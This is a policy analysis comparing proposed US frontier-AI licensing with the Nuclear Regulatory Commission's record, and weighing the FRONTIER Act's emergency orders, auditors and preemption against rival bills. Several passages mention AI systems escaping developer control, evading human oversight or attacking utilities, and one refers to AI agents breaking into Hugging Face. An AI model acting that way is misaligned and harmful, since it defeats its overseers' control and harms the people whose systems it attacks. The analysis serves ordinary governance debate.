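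NuScale's experience shows the risk of requiring a separate rule for each AI license. If Congress did so, a model would have to go through rulemaking, one of the slowest procedures in US administrative law, before its release.

### Seven years to a rule for new reactors

The NRC's main licensing rules date from 1956 and were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions from requirements that didn't fit those designs. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write rules that would work for any reactor technology. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the resulting rules, Part 53, are an optional alternative to the older procedures.

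| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Congress orders the rule | January 2019 |
| NRC starts work on it | 2020 |
| Proposal | October 31, 2024 |
| Comments close | February 28, 2025 |
| Final rule issued | March 25, 2026 |
| Rule takes effect | April 29, 2026 |
| Congress's deadline | End of 2027 |

The rulemaking for Part 53, the NRC's optional licensing framework for advanced reactors, took nearly six years, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The NRC finished the rule 17 months after proposing it, while OSHA takes an average of 39 months after a proposal. Some commenters had called earlier drafts unusable, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). An NRC official expects the agency to approve designs under Part 53 in 18 months or less.

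The NRC (2026) finished its new rules almost two years before the deadline set by Congress, which is unusual. But the old rules had assumed one kind of reactor for more than sixty years. An AI agency that wrote its tests around today's chatbots could have to grant exemptions for all later systems.

Political pressure then made the NRC much faster. In Executive Order 14300, of May 23, 2025, President Trump told the agency to rewrite its regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in 18. Its main licensing proposal, published in July 2026, ran to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). By early September, more than six months after the first deadline, the commission had nearly finished its proposals, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

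The NRC finished one smaller rule in less than seven months. It proposed the rule on April 2, 2026, received 136 comments and issued the final text in October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets a company support its application with test results from reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has already tested, but the company must identify every difference between its reactor and the tested one that could affect safety. An AI agency could use CAISI's test results in the same way, since developers already give models to CAISI before release.

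### Did the NRC choke the industry?

In the 2025 order, the President blamed the NRC for the decline of nuclear power. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two reactors authorized since then have entered commercial operation, both at Vogtle.

Critics fault the NRC's incentives. Its staff would be blamed for an accident but not for a reactor that nobody built, and applicants pay for reviews by the hour. The NRC also changed its requirements while companies were designing or building plants. In 2009, for example, it required new reactors to withstand a crash by a large airliner. Westinghouse had to redesign the outer building of the reactor that Southern had chosen for Vogtle while the application was under review.

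But utilities had begun canceling orders in the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought stricter rules. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made ten-year projects expensive to finance. Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues, who studied five decades of construction data, found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labor. They attributed the growing cost of containment buildings only partly to safety regulation.

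The NRC's licenses are the best evidence that regulation was not the only obstacle to new reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 it licensed 14 large reactors, but companies completed only the two at Vogtle, years late and for more than twice the original estimate of about $14 billion. The owners of two reactors in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Most of the others never started construction, partly because natural gas had become so cheap. NuScale lost its first customers ten months after the NRC certified its reactor design. The expected price of the power had risen, and too few utilities had signed up.

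These figures don't show that the NRC was blameless, because they leave out companies that never applied. Preparing an application can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies may have abandoned some better designs for that reason. But during the 2010s licenses were available, and most of the companies that held them chose not to build.

### A good safety record with one bad scare

No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial nuclear plant. The worst accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, released little radiation, and most later studies found no measurable effect on the health of people nearby. This record is partly due to the thick containment buildings that regulators required before the NRC existed.

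Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, came close to a much worse accident under the NRC's oversight. In 2001 the agency's staff suspected that the steel lid of the reactor vessel was cracking and considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining holding back the reactor's cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had wanted to spare the company the cost and had expected something close to absolute proof of danger before closing a plant.

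A company has to prove that its reactor is safe before the NRC licenses it. Once the reactor is running, the burden of proof can shift to the regulator, even if the law hasn't changed. An AI agency would face the same pressure over a model that millions of people used every day.

### When the product waits

A new AI agency would have to write rules by the same procedure as OSHA and EPA, and the same courts would review them. By Mark and Scher's count, getting approval to collect information from companies could take up to 208 more days, though this total seems to leave out the final 60-day review they also list. They think the agency would need a new approval each time it updated its safety requirements. They want Congress to exempt the agency from notice and comment, White House review and the Paperwork Reduction Act.

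Congress might hesitate to waive all of these for an agency with so much power. The NRC's seven-month rule also suggests that ordinary procedure can move fairly fast, but that rule helped companies and had the President's support, and neither would be true of a rule that blocked models.

Workers went on breathing silica dust while OSHA worked on its standard, but when the NRC is slow to license a reactor, the reactor stays off and its owner loses money. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was complete in 1986 but did not get its full-power license until March 1990, mainly because of a dispute over evacuation plans. Its largest owner went bankrupt in 1988, during the delay.

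License holders also have to obey orders, which the NRC can issue faster than rules. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the NRC took a year to order every American plant to keep portable equipment for cooling the reactor and the used fuel in a long power failure. It did not publish the permanent rule until August 2019, after a majority of commissioners had removed a requirement to prepare for larger floods and earthquakes.

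| | Power failures like Fukushima's | Rules for new kinds of reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Problem known | March 2011 | By January 2019 |
| NRC's first public step | Task force report, July 2011 | Start of rulemaking, 2020 |
| Binding measure | Orders, March 2012 | Rule in force, April 2026 |
| What changed later | Narrower permanent rule, August 2019 | Wider rewrite under way in 2026 |
| Power over the developer | Yes, through the license | Yes, through the license |

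Licensing delays also harm the public in ways that are harder to see. Utilities that didn't build reactors burned more coal and gas, and licensing records don't include the people who breathed the fumes. If an AI agency held back a model that was better at finding software flaws, defenders couldn't use it, while attackers might get a similar open-weight model from abroad.

Speed would still matter. Last winter, OpenAI produced a new model every six weeks. At that pace, it would have about 13 newer models ready by the end of an 18-month review, the length the NRC targets for reactor designs. Companies and the White House would press for shorter reviews or exemptions. The agency could review only models much more capable than earlier ones, which is how David Sacks described the purpose of the June executive order, but it would then have to measure capability well enough to identify them.

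Starting the agency would be the hardest part. Private companies have never been allowed to run a reactor without a license, so the NRC inherited no unlicensed ones, but AI models are already on sale. Congress could freeze new releases until the agency had written its criteria, which might take years, or let companies keep releasing models in the meantime. If releases continued, the public would have no more protection during the rulemaking than workers had during the one for silica.

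### Capture by the companies it regulates

A regulator that deals with one industry can come to see problems as the industry does. People who think the NRC held back nuclear power rarely accuse it of this, but others do. As a presidential candidate in 2007, Barack Obama said the NRC had become a captive of the industries it regulates. Fees from those industries pay for most of its budget. Critics have in mind decisions like the one about Davis-Besse.

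An AI agency would be at least as exposed to industry influence as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It would oversee only a few frontier developers, which employ many of the people it would want to hire and would know more about their models than it did. Licensing could also protect those companies from competition, since a large developer can afford an application that would bankrupt a small one. Some people were suspicious of Altman's 2023 request for licensing for this reason.

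Congress could reduce the risk of capture by limiting licenses to the few most capable models and funding the agency from general taxes. It could also require the agency to publish its decisions, as courts do. Sector regulators can also be captured, and the White House's unpublished testing framework already favors the largest developers. An open licensing process would at least let competitors and the public see what the largest companies ask for.

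It would also help to keep promotion and regulation apart, which is why Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission. That separation has since weakened, as the NRC now includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society" among its tasks. CAISI has a similar conflict because it is part of a department whose main purpose is to promote American business.

### A commission the President controls

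Khanna's comparison with the NRC and FERC implies some independence from the White House. Congress gave both agencies several commissioners with fixed terms, and the President could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. That protection was already failing in June 2025, when President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may fire members of the FTC at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, and that an agency uses this power when it writes rules for private parties, judges cases or sues in court. A licensing agency for AI would do at least some of these things.

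Lawyers differ on how far the decision extends. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) interprets it as ending the protection at agencies such as FERC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court ruled only on the FTC, but that similar provisions now look precarious. The same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

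The majority's view has some merit, since voters can hold a President responsible for what an agency does. Presidential pressure also made the NRC write rules faster. But a President could use the same control to approve a favored company's model or to punish a developer, as some critics suspect happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

Congress could still limit a President's influence by requiring a quorum for the agency to act, or more than a simple majority, so that at least one member from the other party had to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules might make an agency slower or unable to act. That would be a serious problem for an agency meant to keep up with AI. With a quorum requirement, the Senate could also stop the agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members.

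Technical advisers offer some independence, but the government can limit their role too. Congress created a committee of outside experts that the NRC must consult on reactor safety. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule restricting the committee's reviews to new or safety-significant questions, partly to meet the President's timetable, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change, and a panel that reviews fewer routine matters may do better work on the rest. But the NRC used a direct final rule, which takes effect without first being proposed unless it draws significant objections.

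### Would a license for models violate free speech?

Nobody has a constitutional right to run a reactor, but a language model produces text, and the First Amendment protects speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and probably to protect a model's answers as the speech of the person using it. They doubt that courts would protect the weights. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get an export license before publishing his encryption program. An appeals court protected the version people could read but did not extend that protection to code meant only for machines, which weights resemble. The decision isn't binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

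Nuclear law also lets the government keep research secret, even when private scientists produce it. Mark and Scher think a similar rule for AI would be harder to defend than a license, because the government can generally block a publication only if it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

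A license for models would have a better chance in court. Mark and Scher argue that even if it restricted speech, it could survive as long as the agency had clear standards, decided promptly, allowed court appeals and bore the burden of justifying each refusal. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. The government could make a similar argument about a model that helps people build biological weapons.

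An applicant for an NRC license has to supply the evidence, and Oklo lost its application because it had not given the agency enough information. If courts treated a model's release as speech, an AI agency might instead have to show that the model was dangerous, much as EPA had to with asbestos, and licensing would lose much of its appeal. The model would stay off the market during the review, but the review would have to be short. Mark and Scher think the agency could avoid this problem by testing what a model does, such as evading human control, and ignoring the opinions it expresses, because courts allow more regulation of that kind. A test for weapons instructions would be harder to defend this way, since the examiner would have to judge the text itself.

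## The FRONTIER Act and other plans to add a central office

Most of the AI bills that members of Congress drafted in 2025 and 2026 would create a federal office to oversee the developers of frontier models. The FDA, the bank supervisors and other sector regulators would go on overseeing what hospitals, banks and employers do with AI. The office would have a smaller role than the NRC, which writes the rules for reactors, licenses each one and inspects it afterwards.

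The case for such a hybrid is that each kind of regulator can do things the other can't. The FDA can judge software that reads lung scans, but it cannot make a developer fix a general-purpose model. No sector regulator was responsible when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because no sector was using the agents. A central office could deal with the developer directly and hire one model-testing team instead of a dozen, and it would not need expertise in lung scans or loans.

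### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most detailed US plan for a hybrid is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and promised the full text later, so the July text was still the only complete version.

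The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer's duties grow with its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
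| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

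The model update that garbled patients' notes would not qualify, however many patients it harmed. The developer might have to publish a report on the new version, but that report would list the languages the model supports without covering how well it reads them. The Under Secretary would have no duty to warn the FDA. There would still be a gap in oversight between the central office and the sector regulators for ordinary faults in models that thousands of companies use.

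A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the IVOs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, whereas the President appoints the department's other under secretaries with Senate confirmation. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, but in June a House committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If Congress passed both, Commerce could have one AI office that tests models and another that regulates their developers.

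Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident such as stolen model weights or loss of control over a model. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These duties fit the 2026 break-ins better than the EU's AI Act does, because they clearly apply to models used only inside the company.

An IVO is a private auditor with a government license. The idea goes back to "regulatory markets", a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield under which governments would license private regulators and hold them to public goals. Under the bill, an auditor would check each year whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and the IVO would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. The IVO would see unredacted records and report at least every six months.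 The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations. The bill does not require the developer to follow them, though the Under Secretary's rules could.

### A dangerous model, day by day

A very large developer might still be using its newest model only internally when its IVO concludes that the model can escape its test environment and attack electric utilities' control systems, and that the danger is imminent. The IVO must then refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

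The Secretary can then issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO determines that the risk is imminent |
| 3 | Last day for the IVO to refer the matter |
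| 4 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 14 | The developer requests a hearing on the last possible day |
| 44 | Last day for the Secretary to rule on the hearing |
| 45 | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 135 | The final order expires unless the Secretary renews it |

Without a final order, the provisional order would have expired on day 49, 45 days after the developer received it. The Secretary can issue a final order only after the hearing is decided and before the provisional order expires. By waiting until day 14, the developer can shorten that period to as little as five days. If the Secretary does not act in time, the order ends, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts. OSHA, by contrast, can miss a deadline by years and lose nothing.

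A final order lasts 90 days. To renew it, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at that time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would require written reasons for an order, conditions for lifting it and publication of any final order. Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce used export controls against it in June 2026. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could limit sector regulators, though they would keep their power over ordinary harms. For example, if bank supervisors told banks to stop using a model because they feared a catastrophic cyberattack, the developer could argue that the supervisors had bypassed the procedure.

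The developer would have the least protection in the first weeks. No court could review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one. The Secretary could therefore hold back a model for 45 days, slightly longer than the time between OpenAI's releases last winter, without a judge seeing the evidence. The Secretary would choose the hearing officer but would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

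It is also unclear what should trigger an order. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that authorizing a shutdown is easy compared with knowing what evidence should trigger it. The FRONTIER Act describes an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one. Before making the finding for a final order, the Secretary must use any test methods Commerce has published, but the department doesn't have to publish any. The 72 hours begin when the IVO reaches its conclusion, which may be weeks after its staff first become suspicious.

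### Three rules in 180 days

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to finish three rules. One would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, another would govern IVO licenses, and the third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties.

The bill requires notice and comment for all three rules and does not waive White House review. Two 90-day reviews and a 60-day comment period add up to 240 days, not counting drafting. The rules would also require companies to submit information, and such requirements normally need separate approval. The office would have to hire its first staff while writing the rules.

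Finishing the three FRONTIER rules in 18 months would be fast. Agencies have met such deadlines when Congress wrote most of the rule itself, as it did for OSHA's needlestick standard, but EPA missed most of its early deadlines under the Clean Air Act. The NRC took more than six months to get from proposal to final text on a small rule that companies wanted.

Parts of the bill would take effect despite the delay. If Congress enacted the July text on July 1, 2027, the emergency power would be available immediately because it doesn't depend on any rule. Commerce would have to open a channel for incident reports by December 28. Large developers would have to publish frameworks and hire yearly auditors by July 1, 2028, even if the rules were late. In this respect the bill is better designed than the statutes that left OSHA and EPA to write nearly all the requirements.

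The IVOs are the exception, because very large developers would not need one until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO able to take on the work. If the rule were issued on time and the first license followed three months later, the requirement would start in March 2029. If the rule took four years, the average in GAO's sample of 16 rules from several agencies, it would start in late 2032. Until then, the Secretary would have to learn of dangers from developers, CAISI or someone like Amazon's chief executive.

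The license could also be hard to grant. The Under Secretary must find that every element of an IVO's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of safety, and nobody yet has tests that could support that finding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same problem with OpenAI's federal blueprint, which relies on audits and severe-risk evaluations whose methods "do not yet exist". An official who applied the standard honestly might refuse every applicant, and the duty to hire an IVO would then never begin. A provisional license that certified something narrower, such as competence to test for cyberattacks, would be more realistic.

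### What states could still do

The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. It targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office.

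States could still regulate deployers and users through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law. They could also protect children from AI and set rules for their own agencies. California's DMV could therefore keep its power over Waymo's permits.

Obernolte and Trahan defend a single national framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their argument is reasonable for paperwork, since different incident forms in three states would add work without making anyone safer. But Congress might replace working state laws with a weaker federal one. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it a "bold bet" to displace named state laws with a federal scheme that courts may not uphold.

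A more immediate weakness of the July text is that it sets no later start date for its ban on state rules, so the ban would begin on the day of enactment. Large developers would then have up to a year before they needed a federal safety framework, and during that time there might be no law requiring one. Congress could fix this in one sentence by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect.

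State safety standards and shutdown powers also fall outside the ban's three areas. In November California released recommendations that include state-set baseline standards and emergency shutdowns. A developer would probably argue that the federal act displaced these powers anyway, and the courts would have to decide.

### Other plans for a central office

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a bigger role for CAISI. The center would have licensed the IVOs, had $100 million a year for three years, and offered technical experts higher pay. Developers would have had 15 days to report most serious incidents. The draft created no emergency power to stop a model, and it would have suspended for three years every state law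 aimed specifically at AI model development.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the harm from its preemption of state law outweighed the good in the rest. The July bill preempts fewer kinds of state law, but its preemption has no end date. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", according to Capitol Releases. But the bill dropped the June draft's protection for employees who report violations, so an engineer who confidentially reported an incident to the Under Secretary could still be fired for it.

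Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put testing in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The department would have 90 days to set up its program, and developers that didn't comply would pay at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). Developers would have to submit models before selling them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Within 360 days, after collecting evidence, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency (MIRI, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*). A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would instead have created an AI Safety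 Review Office at once.

House members proposed more plans in 2026. In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). On November 19, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a SAFE AI Act that would combine safety frameworks, outside checks and incident reports with emergency authority over dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), because states could adopt stronger rules.

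*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would involve existing agencies more than any of the bills would. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to agree on a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. They would model it on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. Examiners would work inside AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. The plan would use the sector regulators' knowledge, but getting so many agencies to agree in six months would be difficult.

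New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, creates a central office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A bank regulator has experience with confidential records and inspections, but little with AI models. The state can fine developers that don't report properly, but the office has no power to stop a model.

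In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. His plan would let the government block risky training, and it would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Of these plans, his would most directly limit the speed of development.

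| Plan | Who writes the rules | Who can stop a model | What stays with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Secretary, for limited periods | Uses; state laws on uses |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Largely Congress; CAISI for IVOs | No emergency power; attorneys general can ask a court | Uses; state laws on uses |
| Hawley-Blumenthal, 2025 | Energy Department, then Congress | Developers cannot sell without submitting to tests | Uses |
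| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Federal government | Federal government, in emergencies | Uses; stronger state rules |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state, through its financial regulator | Nobody | Uses; federal powers |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Congress and government | Government, before risky training | Uses |

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also has a frontier AI framework. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded to her plan in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, where Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it is a single statute that overrides state law.

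### Auditors, thresholds and capture

A very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high grades to risky mortgage securities whose issuers paid for the ratings. An IVO with only a handful of possible clients could be even more reluctant to lose one. The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless victims had clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct.

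The bill includes some safeguards. The Under Secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules and could order extra assessments. An IVO would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That would give auditors a strong reason to put warnings in writing. GAO would report every year on the IVOs' independence. The simplest remedy would be for the Under Secretary to assign IVOs and pay them from a fee on developers. The bill already includes a registration fee for developers.

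Some people would rather have CAISI do the testing. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues instead for licensed auditors, which it says would attract money and talent to a science now practiced by a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research. That is a good argument for private testers, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose them.

The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold shares the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in the EU's. It also has another, because the Under Secretary could raise the limits but never lower them. As developers learn to train strong models with less computation, a dangerous model could need fewer than 10^26 operations, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against it. The bill does count later training as well as the original run, which makes the limit harder to avoid. The spending tiers make sense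 for paperwork duties because they spare small companies, but the emergency power should depend on what a model can do.

Another objection is that companies would still write their own safety frameworks. In a September letter to Senate leaders, advocacy groups demanded that the government set binding standards and require independent audits (ARI, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would partly meet these demands, since the government would set minimum requirements and IVOs would judge whether the frameworks are adequate.

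Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is fair in general, because an industry leader can benefit from rules that its rivals struggle to meet. But the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, and a waiting period before using a much stronger model would slow the leaders first. A bigger risk is that the industry captures the office itself. A Commerce Secretary who works closely with the industry would choose the Under Secretary, who would decide which auditors get a license. Senate confirmation would be a modest safeguard.

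### The Congress that meets in January

Bills that this Congress does not pass will expire when the next one convenes on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). They are preparing many bills on AI and data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

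The Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026) published a letter on November 19 that asks the candidates for Senate majority leader for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". The letter mentions outside evaluation of models, a possible ban on AI systems that improve themselves, and a special Senate committee on AI. Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

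Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, by the letter's count. They would still need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes normally required to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all vote. Before the election, President Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thinks he might reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favor lighter rules.

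A revised FRONTIER Act has a better chance than most of its rivals because it has Republican sponsors and gives the White House some of the preemption it asked for in March. Many Democrats and the groups behind the September letter want states to remain free to go further. In 2016 Congress settled a similar conflict over chemicals by giving EPA more power in exchange for wider preemption, and it could make the same bargain here. But Democrats may object to giving the emergency power to Commerce. On November 23 their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of abusing his power and promised an investigation of the department and Nvidia. Giving the emergency power to another department would satisfy them, but it would separate the official who can stop a model from the office that receives the incident reports.
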